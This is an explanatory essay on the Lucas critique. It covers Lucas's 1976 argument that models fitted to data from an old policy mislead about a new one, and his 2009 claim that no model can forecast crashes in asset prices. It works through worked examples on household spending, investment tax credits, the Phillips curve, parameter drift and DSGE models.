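# The Lucas critique and whether economic models can forecast market crashes

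## What did Robert Lucas claim about economic models and about market crashes?

Robert E. Lucas Jr. (1937–2023) was a leading American macroeconomist at the University of Chicago. In a 1976 paper, he argued that economists cannot use a model fitted to past behaviour to predict what a new policy will do, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique. In August 2009, less than a year after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, he wrote in The Economist that no model will ever forecast sudden falls in the value of financial assets such as shares and bonds.

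Lucas's first claim is about changes in policy, and his second is about the timing of falls in prices. They are easy to confuse because both are about things models cannot do.

### Who Lucas was

Lucas came from Yakima, Washington, where his parents had opened a small restaurant called the Lucas Ice Creamery. The downturn of 1937–38 put it out of business, as Lucas recalled in *Robert E. Lucas Jr. Biographical*. He earned a bachelor's degree in history at Chicago, switched to economics because the economic side of history interested him most, and received his doctorate in 1964. By then he was already teaching at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. He returned to Chicago in 1974 and stayed there.

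Lucas met the main ideas behind both claims during his Pittsburgh years, long before he made either. The first claim draws on rational expectations, an idea proposed in 1961 by John Muth, who was Lucas's colleague for his first three years there. The second claim draws on the theory of efficient markets of the Chicago finance economist Eugene Fama, whose student Dick Roll brought it to the same school.

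Lucas was the sole winner of the 1995 Nobel prize in economics. According to the Nobel Foundation's *Robert E. Lucas Jr*, he won it for developing and applying the hypothesis of rational expectations, and so transforming macroeconomic analysis. The University of Chicago, in *Robert E. Lucas Jr., Nobel laureate and pioneering economist, 1937-2023* (2023), recalled the Swedish Academy's judgement that no economist had influenced macroeconomic research more since 1970. The 1976 paper is part of the work the prize honoured. He made the claim about crashes fourteen years after the prize, in a guest column for a general magazine. The column had no equations and no data of its own.

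### Models, forecasts and policies

An economic model is a set of equations that link quantities such as income, spending, prices and employment. Its parameters are the numbers that set how strongly one quantity responds to another, and economists usually estimate them from past data. For example, an ice-cream seller who expects twenty more customers for every extra degree of heat is using a model whose parameter is twenty. The large statistical models of the 1960s and 1970s worked on the same principle but had many more equations, for household consumption, business investment, wages and prices.

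In both 1976 and 2009, Lucas relied on the distinction between plain and conditional forecasts. A plain forecast is a prediction of what will happen, such as that three hundred customers will come on Saturday. A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if some condition holds, such as that three hundred will come if it stays dry. If it rains and only forty people come, the plain forecast was wrong, but the conditional one is still untested.

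Policy evaluation means using a model to compare what would happen under different policies. For a government or a central bank, these are policies on taxes, public spending, interest rates or the supply of money. The ice-cream seller might compare keeping the usual price all week with charging half price every Friday.

Suppose the seller has held a few surprise half-price days in the past, and each one doubled the day's trade. That figure was accurate for surprise discounts, but it is a poor guide to the new Friday policy, because once customers know that Fridays are cheap, some who would have come on Thursday will wait a day. Thomas Sargent, one of Lucas's closest co-authors, preferred an example from football. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, retells it. If the offside rule changes, the players will change how they play, so records of play under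 the old rule become misleading.

### The 1976 paper

The policy question behind the paper was whether a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. The idea came from the Phillips curve, a pattern in past data in which unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high, and high when inflation is low. The intuition is that when few people in a town are looking for work, a café has to pay more to keep its waiters, and then charges more for coffee.

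A. W. Phillips drew the original curve in 1958 from British figures on wages and unemployment for 1861–1913. The curve looks firmer than the evidence behind it, because Phillips averaged the yearly figures over longer periods and fitted his line to just six of the resulting points, as King (2008) explains in *The Phillips Curve and U.S. Macroeconomic Policy*. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow produced an American version that used prices instead of wages, and presented it as a menu for policy. Stable prices would require 5 to 6 per cent unemployment in the United States, while 3 per cent unemployment might require accepting price rises of 4 to 5 per cent a year. They warned that the menu applied only to the next few years and that changing expectations might shift it.

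Despite that warning, economists came to treat the menu as a long-run trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which King reports was at the core of most prominent macroeconomic models by 1969. Economists simulated a range of hypothetical policies in these models and recorded the average inflation and unemployment under each. The results seemed to give governments a reason to choose sustained inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued from economic theory that a permanent change in inflation would not change average unemployment, but when economists tested this claim in the major models, the simulations uniformly contradicted it.

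Theory and the major models disagreed, and Lucas sided with theory. He argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the features that make a model good at short-term forecasting have nothing to do with whether it can evaluate policy. Simulations with the major models, he wrote, "can, in principle, provide no useful information" about what alternative policies would actually do. On this view, a closer fit to past data would not fix the simulations, because they go wrong only when policy changes and people's decisions change with it.

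Lucas wrote of the "unquestioned success" of the forecasters and expected them to get even better, so his complaint was not that the models forecast badly. Anyone who cites the critique to explain a bad quarterly forecast made under a steady policy goes well beyond what he wrote.

To work out how people would respond to a policy, Lucas assumed that they have rational expectations, meaning that their forecasts match the probabilities implied by the model itself. For example, a commuter whose train is late one morning in five has rational expectations about it if she plans her week on those odds. She will still get caught out on some mornings, but she will not go on believing for years that the train is always punctual. Lucas denied that this assumption credits people with "unnatural powers" of seeing through every policy at once. He made the more modest claim that an outside observer can predict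 people's responses only when there is reason to think that the observer and the people understand the policy in the same way.

Lucas's paper appeared in print in 1976, but academic economists had known and discussed it since 1973, according to Goutsmedt and colleagues. An earlier study, *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015), reads the paper partly as an attempt to explain stagflation, the combination of high inflation and high unemployment that the United States suffered in the 1970s. This reading has some support, since Lucas remarked that the Phillips curves in the models had caught the start of the inflation then under way but missed the unfavourable shift that followed. But American inflation peaked at 12 per cent in December 1974 and again at more than 14 per cent in March 1980, both after the argument was in circulation, so Lucas was hardly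 explaining the worst of it with hindsight.

Stagflation gave the paper a much larger audience. Members of the US House of Representatives discussed the critique in February 1977, and The Wall Street Journal ran two articles about it that April and June. People soon used the term "Lucas critique" for more than the paper had argued. Lucas said in 2012 that the critique had "a life of its own" and meant different things to different people, a comment that Goutsmedt, Guizzo and Sergi cite in *An Agenda without a Plan*.

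### The 2009 article

Lucas's second claim began as a reply to three articles on the state of economics that The Economist ran in mid-July 2009, during the world economy's worst slump since the 1930s. The leading article, *What went wrong with economics* (2009), set out three charges against macroeconomists and financial economists: that they had helped to cause the crisis, that they had failed to see it coming, and that they had no idea how to fix it. The magazine called the first charge half right, saw merit in the second, and described economists as divided over how to fix the crisis. It also defended economics as a whole against the idea that the crisis had discredited it.

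The harsher language came from economists the magazine quoted. Paul Krugman feared that most macroeconomics of the past thirty years had been "spectacularly useless at best, and positively harmful at worst". Willem Buiter said university training in the subject had been a "costly waste of time". Brad DeLong accused Lucas by name, along with his followers, of making basic errors of analysis.

Lucas (2009) replied on 6 August with *In defence of the dismal science*. He thought the picture of his profession was a caricature, and he asked what the public could reasonably expect of economists. He wrote that the public could never expect "a set of models that forecasts sudden falls in the value of financial assets", and that economists had known this for more than forty years.

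Lucas based his claim about market crashes on Fama's efficient-market hypothesis, the claim that the price of an asset reflects all relevant, generally available information. For example, when a city announces a new railway station, nearby house prices rise on the announcement, before the station opens. Lucas reasoned that if a formula could reliably predict a fall in prices, investors would learn of it and the fall would come sooner. "Efficient" here means only that people use information in their own interest. Lucas warned against taking it to mean that the resulting prices are good for society.

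Lucas's claim is about forecasting when prices will fall, and it allows that economists may know that they could. He said that Frederic Mishkin, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had recognised the potential for a financial crisis in 2007, and that its chairman, Ben Bernanke, certainly had too. The Economist had cited Mishkin's simulations from the summer of 2007, which showed mild outcomes, as an example of failure. Lucas replied that they were a conditional forecast of what to expect if no crisis occurred. Whether that is a good defence is part of the wider dispute over 2008.

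### Crashes, crises and recessions

Lucas's article refers to several kinds of bad event. He starts with sudden falls in asset values, but three sentences later his imaginary formula forecasts "crises". The lesson he draws for policy concerns "crises and recessions". The distinction matters because someone who can predict one of these events may be unable to predict another.

A crash is a large, fast fall in asset prices. Researchers use different thresholds for how large and how fast the fall must be, so a success rate for predicting crashes means little unless we know the threshold. A financial crisis is a period of severe trouble in the banking system, when banks fail or stop lending to one another. A recession is an economy-wide fall in output and employment that lasts for months or longer.

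Stock market crashes, recessions and banking crises can happen separately. The American stock market crashed in October 1987, in the middle of what The Economist called a "quarter-century of tranquillity" for the wider economy. The deep American recession that ended in 1982 was caused mainly by the Federal Reserve's campaign against inflation, and no banking collapse set it off. In 2008 all three happened close together, which is one reason why arguments about who foresaw "it" are so hard to settle. According to Lucas, a fairly ordinary recession, led by the decline in house building, was already under way before Lehman Brothers failed in September and asset prices plunged. An economist could have correctly predicted a recession from the state of the housing market and still have had no idea what would happen to share prices that autumn.

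The efficient-market hypothesis is about market prices, so it applies most directly to crashes. Banking trouble and falling employment affect prices but are not prices themselves. Investors who expected a banking crisis would sell bank shares, but showing that nobody can forecast the fall in those shares would not by itself show that nobody can forecast the crisis.

The 1976 claim applies only where policy changes, and Lucas offered a partial solution. He thought that economists could make conditional forecasts if the government followed a policy rule, a stable and well-understood way of responding to the state of the economy. He ruled out predicting the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions, even with future models. The 2009 claim applies even if policy never changes, and he offered no solution to it. Neither claim follows from the other. A model whose parameters stayed the same through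 every change of policy might give no warning of a crash, and a crude statistical pattern that did give warning might be useless for choosing between two tax systems.

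## Why can a model that forecasts well mislead about a change of policy?

The parameters of a model describe how people behaved under the old policy, so the model can forecast well while that policy lasts and still mislead about a new one. Lucas argued this in general terms, then worked through three examples, on household spending, business investment and inflation. Sargent (2024), in *Critique and consequence*, added a fourth, based on his own work with Neil Wallace.

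### The standard model and Lucas's replacement

Lucas started from the equation that, in his view, lay behind virtually all quantitative advice on economic policy:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, including its output, prices and employment. x(t) is the set of outside forces acting on it, including tax rates and other policy choices, and e(t) is a random shock. The economist chooses F, the form of the equations, in advance and estimates θ, the list of parameters, from past data. Given this year's economy and policy and a shock, the equation produces next year's economy.

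To evaluate a policy, an economist runs the equation forward under two different future paths for, say, the income tax rate and compares the results. The comparison is valid only if θ is the same on both paths, and Lucas called this the central assumption of the approach.

His objection concerns where θ comes from. The parameters summarize how households and firms decide things such as how much to save, whether to buy a machine, and what price to accept. Most of these decisions depend on what people expect to happen. The standard model allows any path of tax rates, but people can't work out how much to save if they know only that future taxes could be anything. They need some view of what is likely, and θ reflects the view they held during the years the data cover. An economist who changes the policy but keeps θ fixed therefore assumes that people will still expect the old policy after it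 has ended.

Lucas proposed two equations in place of one:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), e(t))

G is a policy rule, λ is the list of numbers that define it, and η(t) is a random departure from it. Suppose a government cuts the income tax by half a percentage point for each point of unemployment above 5 per cent. The half and the 5 belong to λ, and a change of policy is a change in these numbers. Such a change puts tax rates on a different path. It also changes how people behave once they understand the new rule, which is why θ is now written as θ(λ). A simulation with the standard model includes the change in tax rates but leaves out the change in behaviour.

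Lucas claimed little originality for this argument. He credited Frank Knight, Friedman and Muth, and noted that founders of econometrics such as Jacob Marschak had anticipated most of his criticisms. He condensed it into what he called a single syllogism. A model consists of people's decision rules, and those rules vary with the conditions people face. Policy is one of those conditions, so any change of policy will alter the model.

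The logic is hard to fault, but it doesn't establish how much a model's parameters will change. It holds whether a parameter moves by 1 per cent or doubles. Lucas and Sargent conceded in 1979 that whether the parameters of a particular model stay constant is an empirical question. Goutsmedt and colleagues draw attention to this remark because later accounts so often treat the critique as pure logic. The three examples show that the error can be large under ordinary assumptions and numbers, but they are not evidence from real economies.

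### Household spending

The spending example builds on Friedman's theory that households spend a fixed share, k, of their permanent income. Permanent income is the steady yearly income worth as much as the uneven stream they expect. A teacher who wins $1,000 in a raffle will raise her yearly spending by much less than one who gets a $1,000 rise in her yearly salary.

Permanent income depends on this year's income and on the household's forecast of later years. The forecast gets the weight β, the factor by which the household discounts the future, and this year's income gets the remaining 1−β. With β = 0.95, a dollar next year is worth 95 cents today. Muth worked out the best forecast for a household whose income changes partly for good and partly for a while, when it cannot tell the two apart. It should take an average of its past incomes and shrink the weight by a factor λ for each year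 further back. (Lucas reused his Greek letters from one example to the next, so this λ has nothing to do with the policy rule.) Putting the pieces together gives an equation for spending, c(t), in which y(t) is now the household's income and u(t) is a random element:

c(t) = k(1−β)y(t) + kβ(1−λ)[y(t) + λy(t−1) + λ²y(t−2) + …] + u(t)

An economist could find this equation by trial and error, without knowing anything about permanent income, and would forecast the household's spending well with it. The equation is a reduced form, a statistical relationship between observed variables that mixes people's aims with their expectations. Here k and β reflect what the household wants, and λ reflects how its income has behaved so far.

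Now the government announces a permanent supplement of $1,000 a year. The household's permanent income rises by $1,000 at once, and its spending rises by k times $1,000 in the first year. The old equation, however, treats the supplement like any other rise in income, which may or may not last. It predicts a share 1−βλⁿ of the true effect in year n. With β = 0.95 and λ = 0.6, that is 43 per cent in the first year, 66 per cent in the second, 79 per cent in the third and 93 per cent in the fifth.

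Although the error shrinks, the old equation can still be wrong in the long run. Lucas showed this with a supplement that grows every year. If it grows by 2 per cent a year, the effect predicted by the old equation settles at about 60 per cent of the true effect. Lucas wrote that the ratio of the predicted effect to the true one could end up above or below one, but his equations put it below one for every growing supplement, because an average of past payments is always smaller than the payments to come.

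A policy can also change behaviour without changing anyone's average income. Suppose the government adds or subtracts a random amount from people's pay each year, averaging zero. Income becomes noisier, so a sensible household gives less weight to the latest figure. If the policy doubles the variance of the temporary part of income, λ rises from 0.6 to about 0.7. With k equal to one, an extra dollar then raises spending by 34 cents instead of 43. The old equation still predicts average spending correctly, but it overstates how strongly spending reacts to each payment.

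All of this assumes that the household understands the policy. The economist Franklin Fisher had objected that governments may be able to fool all of the people some of the time. Lucas granted the point but denied that it helps the old equation, since nobody can say how people will respond to a policy they have misunderstood. But a household that sees only its total pay, and doesn't know that anything has changed, will treat the supplement like any other rise, so the old equation is exactly right until the household notices the change. Lucas's reply is stronger if he means that nobody can predict when that will be.

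### Investment and the tax credit

An investment tax credit lets a firm subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. Governments have used it to fight recessions, expecting firms to bring forward purchases while the credit lasts. In 1967, Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effects of American tax changes, in work that Lucas considered conditional forecasting at its best. But they assumed that firms regard every tax change as permanent. A firm has no reason to hurry for a permanent credit, so their method leaves out the incentive to buy early that makes the credit useful against a recession.

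The size of the effect depends on what it costs a firm to use a machine for one year. In an example with the figures Lucas used, a machine's price is $100, the cost of capital is 14 per cent a year and depreciation is 15 per cent. Without any credit, buying the machine costs the firm $114 by the end of the year, including the cost of capital. The machine is then worth $85, so a year's use costs $29.

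With a permanent 10 per cent credit, the machine costs $90, or $102.60 with a year's interest. Next year's buyers can also get new machines for $90, so the remaining 85 per cent of this one is worth only $76.50. A year's use costs $26.10, which is $2.90 less than without the credit. If the credit ends after one year, the firm still pays $90, but next year's buyers have to pay $100 for a new machine, so the remaining 85 per cent is worth $85. A year's use then costs $17.60. The temporary credit saves the firm $11.40, nearly four times as much as the permanent one.

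The same reasoning works in reverse when firms expect a future credit. If they are certain it will arrive next year, a machine bought now for $100 will soon have to compete with new ones at $90. A year's use then costs $37.50, compared with $29 when nobody expects a credit, so firms wait and investment drops before the credit begins.

Lucas combined these effects by supposing that the credit switches on and off at random, with probabilities that firms know. Let q be the chance that a credit now off will be on next year, and p the chance that a credit now on will still be on next year. With r for the cost of capital and δ for depreciation, switching the credit on lowers the yearly cost of a machine by the value of the credit times

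1 + r + (q−p)(1−δ)

In the permanent case that Hall and Jorgenson assumed, q is close to zero and p is close to one, so the expression is about r + δ, or 0.29. If the credit alternates between on and off, q is close to one and p is close to zero, and the expression is about 2 + r − δ, or 1.99. If the credit stays off for five years on average and then on for one year, q is one fifth and p is zero, and the value lies between the other two.

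| Pattern of the credit | Cost of a year's use with the credit on | With the credit off | Difference | Ratio to the permanent case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comes as a surprise and stays for good | $26.10 | $29.00 | $2.90 | 1 |
| Off for five years on average, on for one | $17.60 | $30.70 | $13.10 | 4.5 |
| On and off in alternate years | $17.60 | $37.50 | $19.90 | 6.9 |

In Lucas's model, the capital that firms want rises in proportion to the fall in its yearly cost, so the ratios in the last column are also the ratios of the effects on investment. He concluded that the credit might stimulate investment several times as much as the Hall–Jorgenson estimates implied.

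These ratios are rough. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected a smaller ratio with more realistic delays. The ratio also depends on the length of the period. If the credit alternates every six months, with the cost of capital and depreciation halved to match, the ratio rises to about 14. The ratios compare years with and without the credit under a policy that firms already understand, so they do not measure what happens when a country first adopts such a policy.

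The actual American investment tax credit was harder to predict. Congress enacted it in 1962, when the economy was weak, suspended it in the boom of 1966 and repealed it in 1969. It brought the credit back in 1971 and raised it from 7 to 10 per cent in the recession of 1975. In hindsight the sequence looks like a rule for steadying the economy, but nobody had announced one. Taylor (1982), in *The Swedish Investment Funds System as a Stabilization Policy Rule*, thought it unlikely that firms had expected the pattern. Lucas had the same difficulty with the 1962 credit. To measure its effect, an economist would have to know what rule companies thought the government was following, and the policy was so new that they may not have had one in mind.

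Later American evidence supports the claim that firms shift their purchases to catch a temporary incentive. House and Shapiro (2008), in *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives*, studied bonus depreciation, which let firms deduct the cost of certain investments from their taxable income sooner than usual. They estimated that investment in the favoured kinds of capital rose by 6 to 14 per cent for every 1 per cent of the price that the subsidy was worth. They argued that firms are especially willing to shift the timing of long-lived investments, presumably because a year's difference matters little for something that lasts decades. The same holds in Lucas's formula, where lowering depreciation from 15 to 5 per cent raises the ratio for alternate years from about 7 to 11. But in the working paper of the same title, House and Shapiro (2006) estimated that bonus depreciation raised total output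 by only about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

### Inflation and output

The third example is about the Phillips curve. Lucas used a single assumption about what people can see to build an economy in which high inflation and high output go together in the data, but a government gains nothing by choosing high inflation.

A simple example is an economy that produces only bread, with a baker in each of many towns. Each baker sees the price in her own town and learns the general price level only later. If the price has risen only in her town, she should bake more, because the money she earns will buy more elsewhere. If prices have risen everywhere, the extra money buys nothing extra, so she has no reason to change how much she bakes. When she sees her price rise, she has to guess how much of the rise is local.

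Her best guess depends on which kind of change is more common. Lucas wrote σ² for the variance of the general price level around what people expected, and τ² for the variance of local prices around the general level. The share of a price surprise that she should put down to local conditions is

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

If both variances are 1, she treats half of any surprise as local. If the variance of the general price level, σ², rises to 4, she treats only a fifth as local.

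Let β now stand for how strongly bakers respond, meaning the percentage by which output rises when they believe their own price has gained 1 per cent on the rest. Local differences cancel out across many towns, which leaves an equation for the economy as a whole:

output = normal output + θβ × (actual price level − expected price level)

Suppose β is 1 and prices everywhere are 2 per cent higher than people expected. With θ at 0.5, every baker thinks her own price has risen 1 per cent relative to other prices, so she bakes 1 per cent more. Because all the bakers make the same mistake, total output rises. With θ at 0.2, the same surprise raises output by only 0.4 per cent. A government that often stimulates demand by surprise lowers θ, and so weakens the effect it is relying on.

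Suppose that inflation has averaged 2 per cent a year for a long time, with random ups and downs. In the data, output is 1 per cent below normal when inflation is zero and rises by half a per cent for each point of inflation. An economist who fits this line will forecast well. If she uses it to simulate a policy of 6 per cent inflation, she will predict that output stays 2 per cent above normal permanently. But once people expect 6 per cent inflation, it no longer surprises them, and output returns to normal. Her estimate of the old line was accurate, but the line has moved down, so output is now 3 per cent below normal at zero inflation.

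This also explains why the big models seemed to refute Friedman and Phelps. Modellers knew that inflation might affect output with a delay, so they included past inflation in their equations and added up the coefficients to find the long-run effect. Lucas showed that this sum can mislead. Suppose that 0.6 of last year's inflation tends to carry over to this year, and that bakers know this and forecast from last year's figure. With θ at 0.5 and β at 1, the fitted equation has a coefficient of 0.5 on this year's inflation and −0.3 on last year's. The sum is 0.2, which suggests that five extra points of inflation will permanently raise output by 1 per cent. The true long-run gain is zero, because the 0.2 comes from the way inflation persisted under the old policy.

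Glasner (2013), in *The Lucas Critique Revisited*, objected that the example is too narrow. Because it has only one good, the only mistake anyone can make is to misjudge the general price level, so Lucas had excluded every other way an economy can go wrong. Glasner conjectured that if suppliers who earn more in one place also spend more in another, changes in output could build on one another, and output might depend on the price level after all, but he did not work out such a model.

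Glasner is right that an economy of bakers cannot show that steady inflation never raises output in a real economy. But Lucas also used the example for a smaller claim, that the simulations did not test Friedman and Phelps's view. One example is enough to show this if inflation brings no lasting gain in output but the usual calculation still finds one.

### Parameter drift

In the standard model, the parameters θ never change, so a good forecasting record would be evidence that policy simulations are reliable. Only random shocks and a poor estimate of θ could cause forecast errors. A model with very small errors must then have a good estimate of θ, which is all that a simulation requires. Lucas accepted this reasoning but denied that forecasters worked with a fixed θ.

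Lucas pointed to three habits of forecasters. They ignored data from before 1947, although yearly figures for 1929–46 were easy to get and such extreme years should have been especially useful for estimating fixed parameters. They kept re-estimating their equations, but the estimates kept changing. And when an equation's figures had been too high for several quarters, they lowered its constant by the average error before making the next forecast. Such corrections made the forecasts issued with the Wharton model, one of the large American models of the time, better than forecasts from its published equations alone.

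Lucas did not criticise the forecasters for any of this. He thought it would be foolish to keep using an old equation when a revised one fits better. But their habits make sense only if the parameters drift. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had recently proposed a model in which they do:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + ξ(t+1)

Each period, the parameter changes by a small random amount, ξ. Recent data are therefore more informative than old data, and a forecaster is right to correct for the latest errors.

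Small steps in a parameter hardly affect a forecast for the next quarter, but they add up. If a typical step is 0.01 a quarter, the parameter will typically have moved by 0.02 after a year and by 0.1 after twenty-five years, and the uncertainty grows without limit. A model can therefore have small errors next quarter and still be useless for predicting average inflation and unemployment decades from now, which is what the Phillips curve simulations were supposed to show.

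If the drift were purely random, long-run simulations would be imprecise but not biased. Lucas thought part of it was systematic, because people adapt to changes in the things they have to forecast, including policy. (He accepted that some drift has other causes, such as new technology.) A forecaster can track this adaptation by correcting for recent errors, but there are no such errors to correct for when simulating a policy that nobody has tried.

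Lucas considered his conclusion "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting. People usually adapt slowly, and a forecaster who keeps adjusting can keep up. His exception was a policy change that alters behaviour at once, such as an income tax surcharge that everyone knows is temporary. With the numbers from the spending example, and k again equal to one, a one-year surcharge should reduce spending by 5 cents per dollar of tax. The old equation gives 43 cents, so even a forecast for the coming year would be badly wrong.

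Lucas's respect for the forecasters' record also shaped his later work. According to Sargent's *Macroeconomics after Lucas* (2025), one of Lucas's rules for his own research was to preserve the quantitative successes of earlier researchers, including those who built the large models he had criticised.

### What Lucas thought economists could do

Lucas's partial solution was a policy rule that people understand, and the spending example shows how it would work. An economist who knows k, β and how income will behave under the new rule can calculate the household's new λ and forecast its spending. If a government instead changes course through a series of unexplained decisions, people find out only gradually and may at first take the change for random noise, so the economist cannot tell which λ they are using. The same problem can arise when a government openly changes the rule, because Lucas's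 method works only once people understand the new rule, and he accepted that there would be many periods when they did not.

Sweden had a policy of roughly this kind from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s. Firms could set aside up to 40 per cent of their pre-tax profits in an investment fund if they deposited a little under half of that, interest-free, at the central bank. The government announced that in recessions it would let firms withdraw the deposits to pay for new investment, and it did so in 1958, 1962 and 1967. Taylor calculated that the combined tax advantages were worth a discount on a new building of 15 to 21 per cent in years when the government did not release deposits, and around 40 per cent in 1959 and 1967.

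Officials kept some discretion. In early 1962 the Labour Market Board saw signs of a recession and told firms that a release was likely. It announced the release on 11 May, and firms had to start building before November. Taylor judged that the officials' duties were precise enough for firms to know the rule, though not the dates. He thought this uncertainty was essential, because firms that foresaw every release exactly would have stopped building just before each one, just as a recession was starting.

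The Swedish case shows what θ(λ) can look like in practice. Firms normally invest more when demand rises, and economists call the strength of this response the accelerator. For building projects that take a year, Taylor derived it as

accelerator = va − (g/bd)[1 − ab(1−h)]

The policy appears only in g, which measures how much cheaper investment becomes in a slump. A larger g makes the accelerator smaller. The other letters describe firms and their markets: v is the amount of capital they want per unit of output, a is how long changes in demand last, b is the discount factor, h is depreciation and d is the cost of having the wrong amount of capital.

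In Swedish manufacturing the accelerator was close to zero between 1961 and 1975, while in the United States it was clearly positive. An economist with only the Swedish data might have concluded that Swedish firms barely adjust their investment to demand, but that conclusion would not have held without the scheme. By the mid-1970s the scheme had become a permanent subsidy, and a positive accelerator appeared in the data.

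The policy probably explains only part of the difference. Taylor estimated that without the scheme the Swedish accelerator would still have been at most half the size of the American one, partly because changes in Swedish demand were short-lived. Changes in Swedish demand also lasted longer in the later period, which alone could have raised the accelerator. Martin Baily, commenting on the paper, added that none of the responses was estimated very precisely.

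In 1976, Lucas allowed that a capable person or group with discretion might do better than any rule, but said that nobody could ever confirm this from data. Kydland and Prescott (1977) went further in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They argued that rules lead to better results because, if people have rational expectations, a government that always does what seems best in the current situation ends up with too much inflation and no less unemployment.

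A few years later Lucas spoke at a conference session titled "Macroeconomic Policy, 1974/75: What Should Have Been Done?" and declined to answer the question. He explained in *Rules, Discretion, and the Role of the Economic Advisor* (1980) that an answer would require either that households and firms follow fixed decision rules whatever the government does, or that economists know what people expected in 1974 and how each possible action would have changed those expectations. He saw no scientific ground for believing either.

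In the same chapter Lucas endorsed a set of rules adapted from Friedman, including 4 per cent annual growth in the money supply and tax rates that do not respond to recessions. He kept this preference separate from the argument about models. Economists could compare Friedman's rules with others, including rules that react to the state of the economy, and Lucas noted that Taylor had already built a model in which a reactive rule did better than steady money growth. He wrote that the best rule depends on what causes recessions and how they develop, and that this could not be settled by assuming rational expectations alone.

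## Can a model be built whose parameters do not change with policy?

Lucas's solution works only if some parameters stay the same when the policy rule changes, as k and β did in his spending example. Economists call such parameters structural, or policy-invariant. A parameter can be structural for one policy change but not for another.

### Autonomous relationships

Economists were looking for such parameters long before Lucas. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, used the example of testing a car on a flat, dry road to find how its top speed depends on how far the driver presses the pedal. The results would be good enough for driving on that road, but they could fail if some part of the car changed, while the physical laws behind each part would still hold. Haavelmo called a relationship autonomous if it keeps holding when other parts of the system change.

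Jacob Marschak pointed out in 1953 that forecasters can often do without autonomous relationships. If a tax has never changed and is not about to, the past relationship between a firm's output and its profit is enough to predict the profit. An economist needs to know more only when the tax is going to change.

Leonid Hurwicz concluded in 1962 that nothing is structural in itself, writing that "the concept of structure is relative to the domain of modifications anticipated" (quoted in Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, 2008). Two economists considering different policy changes can therefore disagree about which parameters are structural and both be right.

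For example, suppose a city lets people buy and sell taxi licences. Let x(t) be this year's profit from a licence, measured as the amount above normal, and y(t) the price of a licence, measured the same way. Buyers pay for this year's extra profit plus the discounted extra price they expect next year:

y(t) = a·E[y(t+1)] + x(t)

E stands for an expectation, and a is the discount factor, here 0.9. The city regulates fares, and its rule determines ρ, the share of any extra profit that remains a year later. Buyers who see an extra profit of x this year expect ρx next year, ρ²x the year after, and so on. Discounting these amounts and adding them up gives

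y = x + aρx + a²ρ²x + … = x / (1 − aρ)

When ρ is 0.5, an extra dollar of profit raises the price by $1.82. If the city changes its rule so that ρ is 0.9, the same dollar raises the price by $5.26, because the profit lasts longer. An economist who keeps using 1.82 will underestimate the effect by almost two thirds, even though buyers discount the future at the same rate as before.

She can avoid the mistake by working backwards. She finds ρ = 0.5 from the record of profits under the old rule and 1.82 from the record of prices. Only a = 0.9 fits both, and with it she can calculate 5.26 before the city tries the new rule. But a is structural only for changes in the fare rule. If the city puts a 20 per cent tax on licence sales, an owner who sells next year keeps four fifths of the price, and a falls to 0.72.

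Haavelmo later described the same step at a conference of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, published as *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*. He said that the value of a parameter, rather than the expected value of y for a given x, may link the past to a new economic regime. Another speaker could not see the difference, arguing that an equation for y in terms of x surely gives the expected value of y. The two do differ in the case of the licences, where the expected value of y is 1.82x under one rule and 5.26x under the other, while a is 0.9 under both.

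### How a DSGE model answers the critique

DSGE models apply this method to a whole economy. The economist specifies what people want, what firms can produce, what limits they face, and how policy responds to the economy. In a simple version, a household with a fixed discount factor decides how much to spend and how many hours to work. A firm turns labour and capital into output, with productivity that varies at random. The policy rule might have the central bank raise its interest rate by 1.5 percentage points for every point that inflation rises.

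Next she solves the model by finding the best decisions for each household and firm, given the policy rule and everyone's rational expectations about the result. She estimates the parameters by searching for the values at which the solved model best fits the data. To study a stricter central bank, she changes the 1.5 in the policy rule to 2, keeps the discount factor and the technology the same, and solves the model again. The households and firms now make different decisions, a change that simulations with the older models left out.

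According to *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* (2022), the usual history treats Kydland and Prescott's 1982 model as the breakthrough. Two years earlier, Lucas had described the task as writing a computer program that takes policy rules as input and gives statistics on the resulting economy as output (quoted in Moll, *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, 2024). By 2007 the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and many other institutions were estimating DSGE models for policy analysis and forecasting.

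All this depends on tastes and technology staying the same when policy changes. Lucas said that the older models were not structural. But as Cogley (2008) observed in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, Lucas did not say that DSGE models are structural.

### Does price stickiness change with inflation?

Economists have most often suspected the parameter for how rarely firms change their prices of changing with policy. Many DSGE models use a device that Guillermo Calvo proposed in 1983, in which a lottery each quarter decides which firms may set a new price. The rest keep their old price or adjust it mechanically for inflation. The chance of losing the lottery is fixed, and modelers treat it as structural.

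Real firms choose when to change their prices. A café can keep the same menu prices for a year when inflation is 2 per cent, but at 12 per cent it would soon be selling coffee too cheaply. If a central bank allows more inflation, firms should reprice more often, so the chance that a firm keeps its price unchanged in a given period should fall.

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez looked for parameter drift in 184 quarters of American data. They estimated a DSGE model in which a parameter could change over time and people knew that it did. The average time between price changes was long in the late 1950s, fell quickly in the 1960s and began to rise again in the late 1970s, roughly the opposite of inflation. They concluded that parameters described as structural are "less so than we often claim", and recommended more work on models in which firms decide when to change their prices.

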